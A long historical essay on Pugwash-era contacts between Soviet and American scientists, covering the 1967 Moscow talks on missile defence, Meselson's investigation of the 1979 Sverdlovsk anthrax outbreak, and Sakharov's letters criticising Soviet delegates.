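It was slow to start. A committee of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences in Boston ran the American side, and its early chairmen included Leghorn and Brennan. Doty then led it until 1975, though accounts differ on whether he took over in 1961, 1962 or 1963. According to the American Academy's *Committee on International Studies of Arms Control (CISAC)*, the Ford Foundation provided money in 1963, and Millionshchikov secured the Soviet Academy's cooperation. But Evangelista and colleagues note that in the early 1960s the State Department forbade members of the disarmament agency's advisory board to pursue bilateral contacts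 with Soviet scientists through Pugwash.

In June 1964 the committee held what it counts as its first meeting with the Soviet scientists, two weeks of off-the-record talks in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Rani thinks informal contacts like this one did more to change minds than the main conferences. The head of the Soviet delegation was deeply sceptical in January 1964, but two American scientists who met him before and after the informal meetings found him more sympathetic later that year. Rani does not name him, but the description fits Millionshchikov. The evidence is useful but imperfect, because it comes from Americans, who would have been pleased to think their side had persuaded him.

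The contacts then lapsed for about three years. A report in the National Security Council's *Soviets Invite US Scientists to Arms Control Meeting* (1967) gives Millionshchikov's account. In late 1966 he thought he could invite a group of Americans to Moscow, but he failed to get clearance, which he blamed on the war in Vietnam. In June 1967 he felt the talks were urgent but still did not have clearance. Permission for a September meeting came too late for the Americans to travel. Pavlichenko told them the permission had come "from the top".

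Millionshchikov's account shows how little a vice-president of the Academy could arrange on his own. He took about a year to get permission for three days of conversation, and he wanted no publicity because China might use the meeting for propaganda against the Soviet Union. But once the leadership agreed, he could bring together a group that no American scientist could have assembled.

### Who was in the room

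Seven Americans went to Moscow, including Doty, Wiesner, Ruina and Kissinger. The National Security Archive's *Participants in the December 1967 SADS conference in Moscow* gives their posts. Most were professors who had advised the president or worked on defence research. George Rathjens was still a director at the Institute for Defense Analyses, which did research for the Pentagon, and Kissinger was a consultant to the White House.

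The scientists prepared for the trip with officials. The National Security Archive's *Notes from Washington Meeting* (1967) describes a discussion on 5 December with people from the State Department and the disarmament agency, among others. Almost everyone in the scientists' group thought the most useful result would be getting the Soviet government to begin official talks. Washington had already proposed such talks and was waiting for an answer.

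Doty told the Soviet side that his group's views on strategy were close to the administration's and that it had good contacts in government, but that its members spoke as individuals. Their behaviour in Moscow largely supports this claim of independence, because they criticised American policy in ways that government delegates would have been unlikely to. In *Look* magazine, Wiesner had attacked the American decision to build an ABM system, and he and Ruina told their hosts that they had advised their own government against it. When the meeting turned to Vietnam, Doty said that the Americans widely shared a Soviet colleague's horror at the war.

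The ten Soviet participants included Millionshchikov, Artsimovich, Kapitsa and Emelianov. One of the most active, the radio engineer Aleksandr Shchukin, was a lieutenant general and deputy chief of the Military-Industrial Commission, which oversaw weapons production. Nine more people sat at the back and did not join the discussion. According to the National Security Archive, they included a first deputy defence minister, a colonel general from the General Staff, a Foreign Ministry official and a KGB colonel who worked at the Academy.

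According to an informal CIA comment in the National Security Council's papers, several Soviet scientists had told the Americans that the military was the biggest barrier to talks, because it always seemed to have the ear of Aleksei Kosygin, the prime minister. In December 1967 military officers were sitting behind the Soviet scientists. Their presence let them hear directly an American argument they might otherwise never have heard, but it also gave any Soviet scientist who agreed with that argument good reason not to say so.

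### Three days in Moscow

Ruina explained that the United States planned a "thin" ABM system, with relatively few radars and interceptors. It could stop a handful of Chinese missiles but would be useless against a Soviet attack. He added that American opponents of the system had found it hard to argue against building one while the Soviet Union was building its own. Shchukin asked whether missile defence had led to MIRVs, the new American missiles with several warheads each. Rathjens said it had, though perhaps the United States was overreacting.

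The Americans had also changed their position. Wiesner had brought a memorandum accepting that the practical problem was to limit offensive and defensive weapons together, as the Soviet side had always wanted. The historian Vladimir Khvostov, a former adviser to the Foreign Ministry, said that this was very different from what he had heard at Udaipur. Millionshchikov was very satisfied with the shift in his colleagues' views. The Soviet participants at this meeting welcomed the Americans' change of position, whereas histories of Pugwash usually describe Americans teaching Russians about strategic stability.

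Soviet delegates had good reason to say, with generals listening, that the Americans had come round to the Soviet view. It let them recommend negotiations without admitting that their own side had been wrong. The claim was also partly true, and Wiesner said so in writing.

Shchukin still repeated at length that improving one's defences was perfectly moral. He also raised a good objection to a thin system. If it was too weak to affect the balance between the superpowers, he said, it was a "cobweb" that would not protect anyone from a missile attack. If it was meant for third countries such as China, its purpose would always be ambiguous. The Americans had no real answer, and Ruina suggested that they say "limited" instead of "thin". Millionshchikov replied that this would not help much, since all systems were limited.

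Doty said that the United States had about 2,200 missiles and bombers and had described its planned defence in detail. He asked whether there was a point at which the Soviet Union would also stop building if the United States stayed at that level. Millionshchikov answered with a general statement about confidence between nations and praised Kosygin's mediation between India and Pakistan. He may not have known the answer, and he could not have given it without permission.

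He spoke more openly about why he could not yet take the Americans' questions to his government. He said that if he recommended them to a Soviet leader, he would be examined like a student, and he did not like being unable to answer. This suggests that he could expect a leader to hear him, but that he first had to understand the argument well enough to defend it against people who preferred to build interceptors.

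The Soviet participants took a common position on Vietnam, and Millionshchikov said that Kapitsa's condemnation of the war reflected the views of them all. But when Kapitsa compared the American position in Vietnam to Napoleon's in Moscow, Artsimovich told him that he did not know his history.

### What an instructed speaker can reveal

The earlier calculation about foreign inspectors, again with invented numbers, also shows what Americans could learn about Soviet policy on missile defence from instructed delegates. If an American thinks there is a 20% chance that Moscow is open to limits, and delegates would voice openness 60% of the time when it is but only 5% of the time when it is not, then hearing a delegate voice openness should raise the American's estimate to 0.12/(0.12 + 0.04), or 75%.

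A Soviet listener who starts with the same 20% estimate for Washington raises it only to about 22%, because the Americans in the room opposed missile defence whatever their government thought. The table shows the probabilities behind both results, along with two other cases.

| What the listener hears | Chance of hearing it if the government is open | Chance if it is not | Estimate, starting from 20% |
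|---|---|---|---|
| Instructed delegate voices openness | 60% | 5% | 75% |
| Independent American voices openness | 90% | 80% | 22% |
| Instructed delegate says that defence is moral | 95% | 99% | 19% |
| Instructed delegate voices openness, and a closed government often bluffs | 60% | 50% | 23% |

The third row of this table is about slogans. Soviet delegates had said for years that defence was moral, and they would have kept saying it until their leaders announced a different position. Hearing Shchukin repeat it should hardly have changed anyone's estimate of what those leaders would do. An American discouraged by his speech would have been mistaken, as would a Soviet official who took Wiesner's opposition to missile defence as a sign of what President Johnson would do.

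The last row allows for deception. Suppose a Soviet government with no interest in limits told its delegates to sound open half the time, hoping to delay the American system. A delegate's openness would then be almost no evidence that his government wanted limits. If such a government bluffed 80% of the time, more often than an open one told the truth, hearing a delegate voice openness should lower the American's estimate to 16%. But his estimate will still be above 50% as long as a closed government bluffs less than 15% of the time.

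Officials in Washington had a similar worry. The note with the report on Millionshchikov's invitation called it a sign of interest, but warned that it could be a "fishing expedition" before official talks. A government that only wanted to find out the American position would also have sent the invitation, so the invitation alone was weak evidence. Millionshchikov's difficulty getting permission counts slightly against a planned deception, since a government that wanted to mislead the Americans had little reason to keep them waiting a year. But the Americans knew about this difficulty mainly from Soviet scientists.

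The best evidence of Soviet openness was an agenda item the Soviet side had proposed, on ways of reducing ABM systems "and keeping them thin". There was no reason to keep defences thin if they were harmless. Wiesner noticed this and asked Millionshchikov whether he had meant it. Millionshchikov said yes, although Artsimovich told the Americans shortly afterwards that the Soviet side did not distinguish between thin and thick systems. The Soviet delegates needed approval from the Soviet leadership and are unlikely to have written such an item carelessly, so the Americans probably learned more from it than from any of the speeches.

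### Taking the argument to the leadership

Soviet members of Pugwash could reach decision-makers in several ways. Rani, drawing on Evangelista's book *Unarmed Forces* (1999), says they had personal and institutional ties to Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, to Kosygin, and to the commission that dealt with arms control. Mstislav Keldysh, the Academy's president, gave the SADS participants lunch in December 1967. The political leadership respected him, and he later argued for a policy based on deterrence at an important meeting about offensive forces.

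The leadership also followed the meetings. At a conference in 1967, a leading Soviet scientist argued for limiting missile defence and a Soviet military official argued against it, and their disagreement came to the attention of political leaders. It also showed the foreigners present that the members of the state-selected delegation were not all following the same directives.

We lack a record of a scientist making the case to Brezhnev or Kosygin. Rani finds very little evidence of direct appeals, but rightly points out that we should not expect much, because little evidence survives of any advice to Soviet leaders on arms control. Von Hippel, in *Arms control physics the new Soviet connection*, names Artsimovich and Millionshchikov as the two scientists who helped persuade their government. He was well connected among the scientists involved, but his account is a participant's summary rather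 than a document from the time.

On 24 September 1972, four months after the treaty, Millionshchikov drew up a report to the Academy Presidium on the results of fifteen years of Pugwash. Evangelista, who found it in Moscow, calls it particularly valuable but also says that Millionshchikov was seeking to justify continued government support. The report is therefore limited as evidence about the treaty, because a man who wanted money and permission to travel would be likely to claim some credit for a famous recent success whether or not he deserved it. The title describes the document as a draft, and it survives among Millionshchikov's own papers, so the Presidium may have received something different.

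The report is better evidence of the Soviet group's position. After fifteen years, and with a treaty he could cite, the group's leader, Millionshchikov, still felt he had to explain why Pugwash was worthwhile. In December 1967 the geochemist Vinogradov had complained that not one Pugwash proposal had come into effect. If the Academy's leaders had heard many such complaints, Millionshchikov's report would have been difficult to write.

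### Did the scientists bring about the treaty?

Kubbig makes the boldest claim for the scientists. He writes that the Soviet Union adopted an approach to arms control that had been quite alien to it, and that on missile defence the Americans brought about "a radical change in the Moscow leadership's position". The political scientist Emanuel Adler, whose work Evangelista and colleagues cite, gives more weight to events in the United States. In his account, American experts worked out the theory of arms control, their government adopted it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. If he is right, Pugwash was one of several routes by which the theory reached the Soviet Union, and the negotiations were another.

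Evangelista bases his argument on the fact that prominent Soviet scientists accepted the case against missile defence and had access to the leadership, which began to use the same reasoning in the same years. He also argues that no other explanation is sufficient. But Soviet leaders may have spoken about stability because they wanted an agreement and knew that such language appealed to Americans.

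The main rival explanation is that Soviet leaders had stopped believing in the technology. If an effective defence was impossible, or would cost far more than the missiles needed to overwhelm it, they could give it up without accepting any theory about arms races. They also wanted an agreement with the United States for its own sake. Rani thinks it about equally likely that the leaders had lost faith in missile defence and would have agreed to limits without the scientists' influence, or that they still had hopes for it and needed the scientists to change their minds.

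Rani nevertheless describes the case as a big win for unofficial diplomacy, and a reader of the essay reasonably objected that this does not fit well with even odds. The chance that the scientists were necessary is probably below a half, because even hopeful Soviet leaders would have heard the same argument from American officials. Foster had made the argument to Dobrynin in 1964. Johnson and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, pressed it on Kosygin at a summit in Glassboro, New Jersey, in June 1967, and by most accounts Kosygin reacted angrily.

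Somebody must have told the Soviet leaders that missile defence did not work, probably a scientist or engineer. Soviet experts could have learned this from their own failed projects without meeting an American. But they may have found it easier to say so in Moscow after Ruina and Wiesner, who knew the American programme in detail, told them that the Americans could not make it work either.

The timing of the Soviet change is at least as consistent with bargaining as with persuasion. In September 1967 McNamara announced that the United States would build a thin missile defence system, and the CIA thought the Soviet reaction leaned towards negotiation. Moscow then had something to gain from limits, because they could stop an American system as well as restrict its own. According to the Office of the Historian, Soviet leaders had been delaying talks by linking them to Vietnam and the Middle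 East. The two governments were about to announce talks in August 1968 when Warsaw Pact troops invaded Czechoslovakia.

The scientists kept discussing missile defence during the delay. In February 1969 the American physicist Bernard Feld proposed a freeze on both offensive and defensive systems as a topic for that year's Pugwash conference in Sochi (Feld 1969, in *Nineteenth Conference, Sochi, USSR, 1969 February-1971 January*). The SADS meetings also continued. In Peace Magazine's *How They Ended an Arms Race*, the American physicist Richard Garwin recalls going to Moscow with Doty's group, which sometimes met in the Academy Presidium. Kissinger, who had heard the Soviet scientists' views, had meanwhile become President Nixon's national security adviser, so the American side no longer needed anyone to relay those views to the White House.

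Official talks began in late 1969, and within about a year the two governments had swapped positions. The Soviet negotiators wanted a treaty on missile defence alone, while the Americans insisted on limiting offensive missiles as well. The Soviet position is the strongest sign that Soviet policy had changed since Udaipur, but it does not show why. Soviet leaders may have accepted the stability argument, feared that American engineers would eventually build a better system than theirs, or both.

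Nixon had his own reasons to agree. His ABM programme had survived in the Senate in August 1969 only on the vice-president's tie-breaking vote, so he could not be sure of getting the money to finish it. Burr (2001), in *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, records that Kissinger defended the treaty in June 1972 by arguing that it would reduce the incentive to deploy more offensive missiles. Ruina had made the same argument to the Soviet delegates in 1964.

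The 1972 ABM Treaty allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two small ABM systems each, one around the capital and one around a missile base. In 1974 the two governments cut this to one. The Soviet Union kept the system around Moscow, with up to 100 interceptors. It had given up the right to defend the rest of the country, though it had little prospect of doing so. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

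Events after 1972 offered a partial test of the scientists' dispute and tended to support Blagonravov. The Soviet warhead stockpile kept growing quickly, although there was no longer a national defence for it to overcome. The United States kept its MIRVs, which it had justified as an answer to Soviet defences, and the Soviet Union deployed its own. But the Americans had been right that a defence attracts warheads. Unredacted's *Declassified SAC History Indicates Massive Nuclear Strikes Planned Against Soviet Anti-Missile Sites* (2017) describes American plans to begin a general nuclear war with massive attacks on Soviet ABM sites. These plans remained in force after the treaty because Moscow still had its hundred interceptors.

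## The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak: Soviet testimony and Western scientists, 1979–1994

American scientists could test Soviet arguments about missile defence with their own physics and arithmetic, but they could not test Soviet statements about an epidemic this way. In April and May 1979, at least 66 people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city of 1.2 million people in the Urals. Over the next decade, most of the details about their illness that reached the West came from doctors whom the Soviet government had allowed to speak.

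Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist active in Pugwash work on chemical and biological weapons, questioned these doctors in 1986. He found their account plausible, but later led the study that proved it wrong.

### Tainted meat or a military leak

Anthrax bacteria form spores that can survive in soil for years. People can catch the disease through the skin, by eating infected meat, or by inhaling spores. The skin form usually heals, but the other two are usually fatal without treatment. The infection in Sverdlovsk could have come from the region's livestock, among which anthrax was common, or from Compound 19, a military microbiology laboratory in the city.

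The first report to give the correct time and place of the outbreak appeared in January 1980 in a Russian-language magazine in Frankfurt. It blamed an explosion at a military site and estimated a thousand deaths. Meselson (1988) recounts in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* that the American embassy asked Moscow for an explanation in March. The Soviet Foreign Ministry answered within days that people had eaten meat from sick animals. By then, leaks from the White House had turned the matter into a public accusation. Both countries had joined the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans the development and production of such weapons, so an accident at a weapons plant would have exposed a serious violation.

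The CIA took Meselson on as a consultant that spring, and he stayed in an analyst's spare bedroom. He was most puzzled that new patients had kept arriving for about six weeks. Textbooks gave inhaled anthrax an incubation period of a few days, and a cloud of spores would have blown past within hours. The CIA's working group settled on a theory of two waves, in which some people inhaled spores and others later ate cattle that had grazed on contaminated grass. But its informants had reported no intestinal cases. Meselson recalls wondering whether they could tell intestinal anthrax from the inhaled form (*Corrections and comments on text from Bill Broad*, 2001).

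Zhores Medvedev, a Soviet biochemist living in exile in London, also questioned the story of a military accident (Medvedev (1980), in *Russian germ war fiasco*), though he had little reason to help the Soviet government.

### "A lack of questions for discussion"

Meselson concluded that someone independent had to go to Sverdlovsk, and he asked through Pugwash. In 1983 his cousin Martin Kaplan, Pugwash's secretary-general, introduced him in Geneva to Kirill Dumaev, a Soviet official who was there for Pugwash. In Statecraft's interview *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, Meselson recalls telling Dumaev that he wanted to visit Sverdlovsk, and Dumaev replying, "Why not?"

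Meselson sent a written proposal in July 1983. Paul Doty, who had led the American side of SADS, agreed to join the team, as did the Nobel laureates David Baltimore and Joshua Lederberg. Then a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner on 1 September, and Dumaev wrote that he could not invite Meselson after all.

The Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Chronology* shows that Kaplan tried again in February 1986, writing to both Dumaev and the Academy of Sciences. Academician Fokin (1986) replied for the Academy on 8 May that he did not consider the trip expedient "because of a lack of questions for discussion". Twenty days later the Academy signed the agreement that brought American seismometers to Kazakhstan, so it could admit foreigners to a sensitive area when the leadership wanted them there.

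Kaplan then passed the request to a different official, Viktor Issraelyan, the Soviet disarmament ambassador in Geneva, on 7 July. On 23 August the Soviet embassy in Washington telephoned Meselson with an invitation. Meselson asked the embassy to confirm that the subject would be Sverdlovsk, and it did so a few hours later. But the invitation was to meet doctors in Moscow, 1,400 kilometres from the graves in Sverdlovsk.

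### Four doctors in Moscow

From 27 to 30 August, Meselson met Petr Burgasov, a deputy health minister; Vladimir Nikiforov, an infectious disease specialist; Ivan Bezdenezhnykh, an epidemiologist; and Olga Yampolskaya, Nikiforov's assistant. All four had gone to Sverdlovsk during the outbreak. They answered his questions for most of three days, mainly in Nikiforov's office at the Botkin Hospital.

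*Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (Meselson 1986) sets out the Soviet account in 24 numbered points. According to this account, fodder was short, so the authorities sold private owners a animal feed powder made from ground slaughterhouse waste and grain. A plant at Aramil, near the city, failed to sterilise one 29-ton lot properly and put it on sale on 25 March. Animals began to fall ill on 29 March, and their owners slaughtered them and sold the meat illegally. The account included no inhalation cases among the 96 people who caught anthrax. Of these, 79 had the intestinal form, 64 of whom died, and 17 had the skin form and survived.

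There were good reasons to find the Soviet account credible. Contaminated bone meal had caused anthrax among pigs in Ohio in 1952, and infected sausage had killed 27 people in the Soviet city of Yaroslavl in 1927. Infected meat can be kept in a refrigerator, which would explain why the outbreak lasted six weeks. The doctors said almost no children fell ill because families saved scarce meat for the adult doing the heaviest work and schools served only inspected food.

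The doctors also admitted that a state plant had broken its own rules and that the veterinary service had failed. These admissions were weaker evidence of honesty than admissions usually are, because Moscow could much more easily admit to a badly run bone-meal plant than to a violation of the Biological Weapons Convention.

Much of what the doctors said was true. Animals had died of anthrax in villages south of the city, most of the patients lived in its southern half, and many of them worked at one ceramics factory. The cause the doctors gave was wrong, but a visitor who confirmed some of the other details would have become more confident in the whole story.

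The doctors said that infected meat reached the ceramics factory on 8 April and that people fell ill three to five days after eating it. Factory workers infected by this meat should therefore have fallen ill from about 11 April. By the doctors' own daily figures, 45 of the 96 patients had reached hospital by 10 April. The remaining 51 could have included the 26 or so factory cases, so the figures did not contradict the doctors' account. A list of patients with their workplaces and dates of illness might have disproved it, but the KGB had confiscated the hospital and public health records.

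Meselson noticed some of the gaps. In his notes, he added "(how?)" to an estimate that hundreds or even a few thousand people had eaten infected meat. But the four doctors had worked together and spoke for one ministry, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

We can use rough, invented numbers to estimate how much weight their testimony deserved. Suppose Meselson thought the two explanations equally likely before he flew to Moscow. Doctors approved by the government would blame meat, say, 99% of the time if meat was the cause, and perhaps 95% of the time if it was not. Hearing them blame meat should then have moved him from 50% to 51%. The details of their account deserved more weight only if they were difficult to invent or adapt, and people who controlled the records could do either without difficulty.

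Lederberg went to Moscow that October with a delegation of American scientists and found the Soviet account more convincing than Meselson did. He wrote in a memo that it was "very likely to be true", according to a New York Times report that the NZ Herald reprinted in 2021.

### The lecture tour of 1988

Meselson and the four doctors had agreed that he would bring American specialists to the Soviet Union, that the doctors would lecture in the United States, and that they would publish a paper in English. The lectures came first, with help from Pugwash.

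After a Pugwash workshop on chemical warfare in Geneva in January 1988, Meselson flew to Moscow on an invitation from the Soviet Academy, which he had received through Vitalii Goldanskii, a member of the Pugwash Council. Kaplan then wrote to Colonel-General Nikolai Chervov of the Soviet General Staff, who was coming to another meeting in Geneva that June, and asked him to telephone the health minister's office to speed up the visas. He wrote that the visitors would present the incident "as a natural occurrence" and that this "would go far in neutralizing such accusations" of a weapons accident (Pugwash 1988).

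Kaplan may have chosen these words to appeal to a general. But he was the secretary-general of an organisation meant to bring independent scientists together, and no outside scientist had yet seen Sverdlovsk when he promised the Soviet military that a scientific visit would help clear it. He sent Meselson a copy.

Burgasov, Nikiforov and a third doctor, Vladimir Sergiev, spoke in Washington, Baltimore and Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 10 to 17 April. More than 200 people came. Meselson put leading American specialists on the platform to comment, and he invited the CIA, military intelligence and the army's biological defence laboratory at Fort Detrick. This was a sensible way to expose the doctors to criticism. But the specialists had no evidence of their own to check the story against, so they could only ask whether it fitted what they knew about anthrax, which it did.

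Nikiforov showed colour photographs of autopsies in which the intestines had bled. He had mentioned what may have been the most important clue two years earlier in Moscow. Meselson wrote in his 1986 notes that lymph nodes throughout the body cavity, including those around the lungs, were black and dead. Damage to the nodes around the lungs is typical of inhaled anthrax. Meselson's published summary of 1988 mentions only the nodes that drain the intestines.

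That September he called the Soviet account "plausible and consistent with what is known" about earlier outbreaks. He wrote that the American version needed careful and objective review, and that further Soviet information could remove "any remaining reasonable doubt that the outbreak was a natural occurrence". He also urged the Soviet Union to open the military laboratory to foreign scientists. When asked what the laboratory was for, Burgasov had said that was a question for the Defence Ministry.

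The return visit to Sverdlovsk, planned for January 1989, never took place. Meselson remembers a Health Ministry official saying that he had gone there himself to save Meselson the trouble, and that there was nothing to see.

### The wind on Monday 2 April

Soviet journalists began to ask questions in 1990. In August, *Military Secret* (Zenova, 1990), published in the newspaper *Literaturnaya Gazeta*, demanded an investigation, and Sverdlovsk doctors told reporters that they doubted meat had caused the outbreak. Late in 1991 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, who had been the party chief of the Sverdlovsk region in 1979, ordered his adviser Aleksei Yablokov to find the cause. In May 1992 a newspaper quoted Yeltsin as saying that the KGB had admitted that "our military developments were the cause", but he gave no details.

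Meselson had met Yablokov in the United States and offered to help. Yablokov described Meselson as an active member of Pugwash in a letter of introduction to the regional government. Meselson now had a local university as his host, and he took a team to the city in June 1992 and August 1993. *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) reported the results.

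The team first had to reconstruct the records that the KGB had taken. It started from a list of 68 dead that the Russian government had compiled from KGB files to compensate the victims' families. The anthropologist Jeanne Guillemin, who was married to Meselson, directed interviews with relatives and friends of 43 of the people on the list and with nine survivors or their families. The team also read gravestones, hospital lists and pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. It identified 77 patients, of whom 66 had died.

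Guillemin's most useful question was where each patient had been during the day in the first week of April. The team knew where 66 patients lived and worked, and could place 60 of them in a strip about four kilometres long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city. Five of these 60 lived and worked elsewhere but had attended military reserve classes at an army base in the strip. One man's diary showed that the classes began on Monday 2 April. The patients therefore inhaled the spores on or after that day, and the first of them fell ill on 4 April.

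Weather records from the airport, ten kilometres from the ceramics factory, established the date of the release. Between the start of the classes and the first illness, the wind blew along the strip only on 2 April, from four in the morning until seven in the evening. For the rest of the month, fewer than 2% of the readings showed a wind from that direction. Six villages where livestock had died of anthrax lay along the same line, the farthest 50 kilometres from Compound 19. If privately sold meat had caused the outbreak, the sales would have had to follow that line too.

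A sceptic in Moscow objected that a leak should have caused far more cases close to the laboratory. The study addresses this with a standard model of how a cloud spreads, in which the dose at the centre of the cloud falls by a factor of 40 between 0.3 and 3 kilometres downwind. But the cloud also becomes about ten times as wide and passes over more people, so the total dose across its width falls only by a factor of four.

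The study also explains the six-week span of cases that had misled Meselson in 1980. If everyone inhaled the spores on 2 April, most of those who died fell ill after about nine or ten days, but one fell ill after 43. Experiments on monkeys, published between 1956 and 1966, had already shown that spores could survive in the lungs for weeks and that some animals fell ill only after about 90 days. This evidence, which contradicted the textbooks, was in Western libraries when the CIA's working group met. Meselson's main reason for doubting a leak was therefore a mistake that he could have corrected without Soviet help.

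A leak of less than a gram could have caused the outbreak. About 2% of the workers in the factory's pipe shop died. The team combined an American military estimate that 8,000 inhaled spores would kill half of those exposed with the variation in susceptibility found in monkeys. On these assumptions, nine spores each would kill 2% of the workers. This corresponds to a release of a few milligrams, and less favourable assumptions raise the figure to nearly a gram. American agencies had believed that about ten kilograms escaped, according to Wade (1994), in *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*.

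The study could not show what staff at Compound 19 had been doing with the spores. Officials there said they had been developing a vaccine and knew of no leak. Wade asked why Moscow had gone to such lengths to lie about the outbreak if it had resulted from an accident in permitted research.

### What the doctors knew and what they could say

Some people in Sverdlovsk knew at once that the official story was false. Viktor Romanenko, who worked in the city's epidemiological service, told the New York Times in 2021 that the timing and distribution of the cases pointed to a single airborne release. He and his colleagues still spent months seizing and testing meat. "We all understood that this was utter nonsense," he said. Raisa Smirnova, a ceramics worker who survived, said that before she could go home, KGB agents made her sign a promise not to talk about it for 25 years.

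The pathologists Faina Abramova and Lev Grinberg, who had carried out autopsies, took a greater risk. They kept notes and tissue samples, which Grinberg preserved in secret. In 1993 they published findings showing that the victims had inhaled the spores. The Harvard Crimson's *Meselson Ventures to Russia* remarked that until then, officials could still have claimed that meat was to blame. Much later, geneticists recovered the bacterium's genome from autopsy specimens, according to Infection Control Today's *TGen NAU study generates Soviet anthrax pathogen genome autopsy specimens*.

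It is harder to say what the doctors from Moscow knew. A doctor treating patients could honestly have mistaken inhaled anthrax for intestinal anthrax, because the symptoms are much the same. Yampolskaya, who had sat with Burgasov and Nikiforov in 1986, became a co-author of the 1994 study. Burgasov, who had led the response in 1979, gave the researchers documents about the dead livestock that helped disprove his own account. He may have believed that contaminated meat caused the outbreak, or he may have felt free to help only after the state that had employed him was gone. His 1988 reply about the Defence Ministry fits either explanation, since he would have said the same whether he did not know the answer or was not allowed to give it.

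### The charge of credulity

Critics accused Meselson of having defended Moscow for most of a decade. In 2001 the journalist Bill Broad sent him draft passages that made this accusation, relying partly on anonymous intelligence analysts, and Meselson replied line by line.

He was right about several points. In 1980 he had not ruled out an airborne release, and he told Congress that he could not understand the Soviet explanation if many patients had respiratory disease. In 1989 he testified that "the burden of the evidence available" pointed to infected meat, but Broad's draft had dropped the word "available". He had also repeatedly asked for independent scientists to visit the city. The analysts, for their part, had been wrong about the second wave of infection and probably about the amount of anthrax.

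Meselson's defence of the 1988 article is weaker. He told Statecraft that he had only been reporting what the Soviet doctors said, and that he should have made this clear. Most of the article does report their account. But he also called the account plausible himself, and wrote of removing doubt that the outbreak was natural rather than of finding out whether it was. Wade, who admired Meselson's other work, called the Soviet assurances "a cunning web of falsehoods" and credited him with publishing a conclusion opposite to the one he had favoured.

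Meselson was too impressed by a coherent story, but he does not seem to have been biased towards Moscow. He kept asking for the evidence that could prove him wrong and published it when he found it. In 2021 he said one can "concoct a completely crazy story and make it plausible" by designing it well.

### Pugwash and the secret programme

Pugwash's role was to help arrange contacts. Kaplan carried Meselson's requests to Soviet officials, Goldanskii helped with the invitation of January 1988, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, which sponsored the American Pugwash group, hosted the doctors that April. The doctors spoke for the Health Ministry, not as Pugwash delegates. The field study was a private project that two American foundations paid for.

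Pugwash had also worked on chemical and biological weapons itself, as Perry Robinson (1998) describes in *Contribution of the Pugwash movement to the international regime*. The Soviet Union ran a large secret programme in violation of the convention, partly through a civilian organisation called Biopreparat. A paper from the CSWMD, a research centre at the American National Defense University, attributes the decision to members of the Politburo, the Central Committee and the General Staff. Even scientists inside Biopreparat learned some of its history only because military colleagues let it slip. A Soviet biologist at a Pugwash meeting could therefore have worked on the weapons, known a great deal about the programme, or known nothing about it.

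The evidence about individuals is thin. In an early letter on Pugwash business, Kaplan plans joint work with a Soviet scientist named Zhdanov, as well as with Rotblat and Málek, but does not mention secret research. The evidence about Dumaev is more suggestive. Meselson recalls that Dumaev handled chemistry for the Soviet body that allocated money to major military and civilian projects. But Meselson was 94 when he said this, and in 1983 he had addressed his proposal to Dumaev at the State Committee for Science and Technology. Even if Meselson's memory is right, it does not show that Dumaev had anything to do with anthrax.

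Soviet officials sometimes could not get the facts from their own military. In the later 1980s the members of the Biological Weapons Convention agreed to declare the locations of their high-security laboratories. Meselson says a Soviet diplomat, Nikita Smidovich, took him outside in Geneva and asked for the coordinates of Compound 19, because the Defence Ministry would not give them to the Foreign Ministry. Meselson had the coordinates from the CIA and passed them on.

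## Sakharov's letters: were the Soviet delegates scientists or functionaries?

In 1982 the physicist Andrei Sakharov wrote to Pugwash that its Soviet participants did not act as independent scientists. He called them "well-disciplined functionaries of one gigantic bureaucratic machine". Sakharov had worked within that bureaucracy for twenty years, mostly on hydrogen bombs, before he became the country's best-known dissident. But the authorities had never let him attend a Pugwash conference, so he judged the delegates by what he knew of them in the Soviet Union. Rotblat, who defended them, knew them mostly from their time abroad.

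### The two letters

Sakharov wrote to Pugwash twice. The first letter, from 1975, was probably the text he prepared for a Pugwash symposium on nuclear disarmament in Kyoto that August. A copy of *The Pugwash Conference in Kyoto* (Sakharov, 1975) survives in Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty's collection of samizdat, the unofficial writings that Soviet readers copied and passed on. The catalogue describes it in English as a speech "to be read" in the author's absence, and in Russian as one that was read, so it is unclear whether the participants heard it.

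By 1982 Sakharov was living under police guard in Gorky, a city closed to foreigners. *Two Letters to the Pugwash*, a conference paper from July 2026, quotes his remark about functionaries in its abstract and says that his second letter never reached the anniversary meeting in Canada he wrote it for. The letter arrived in the West months later, so the Soviet participants at the meeting never had to answer him. Rotblat recalled about thirty people visiting Eaton's old house in Nova Scotia that year, which was probably the meeting Sakharov had in mind.

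The charge contradicted what Pugwash believed about itself. That April, Martin Kaplan had written in the Pugwash newsletter that only Pugwash offered "uninhibited and objective private discussions" of chemical weapons between experts from opposing sides.

### From a closed society to an unequal conversation

In the 1982 letter, Sakharov linked the delegates' behaviour to the invasion of Afghanistan, the repression in Poland and the closed nature of Soviet society. His other writings from these years help explain his reasoning.

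Sakharov began from the claim that peace depends on human rights. In his Nobel lecture of December 1975, *Peace, Progress, Human Rights* (Sakharov, 1975), he said that nobody could achieve one of these three goals while ignoring the other two. A pamphlet of his later statements, *Andrei Sakharov From Exile* (Sakharov, 1983), gives a more practical reason. In a democracy, politicians and the public can examine each step in building up weapons. Soviet leaders made these decisions in secret, and the world learned of them afterwards.

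In *Physics Today*, Sakharov (1981) wrote that scientists generally enjoy more independence than other people, but that the main exceptions were in totalitarian countries. Some of his colleagues said they conformed to protect a laboratory or an institute, which he thought was usually a pretext. Others were thinking of their careers, or of foreign travel, "a major lure in a closed country such as ours". Western scientists did not face prison for speaking out, and nobody could keep them quiet by offering a trip abroad. On this view, an invitation to Pugwash gave Soviet scientists a reason to conform, because it was itself a trip abroad, and better discussions could not solve that problem.

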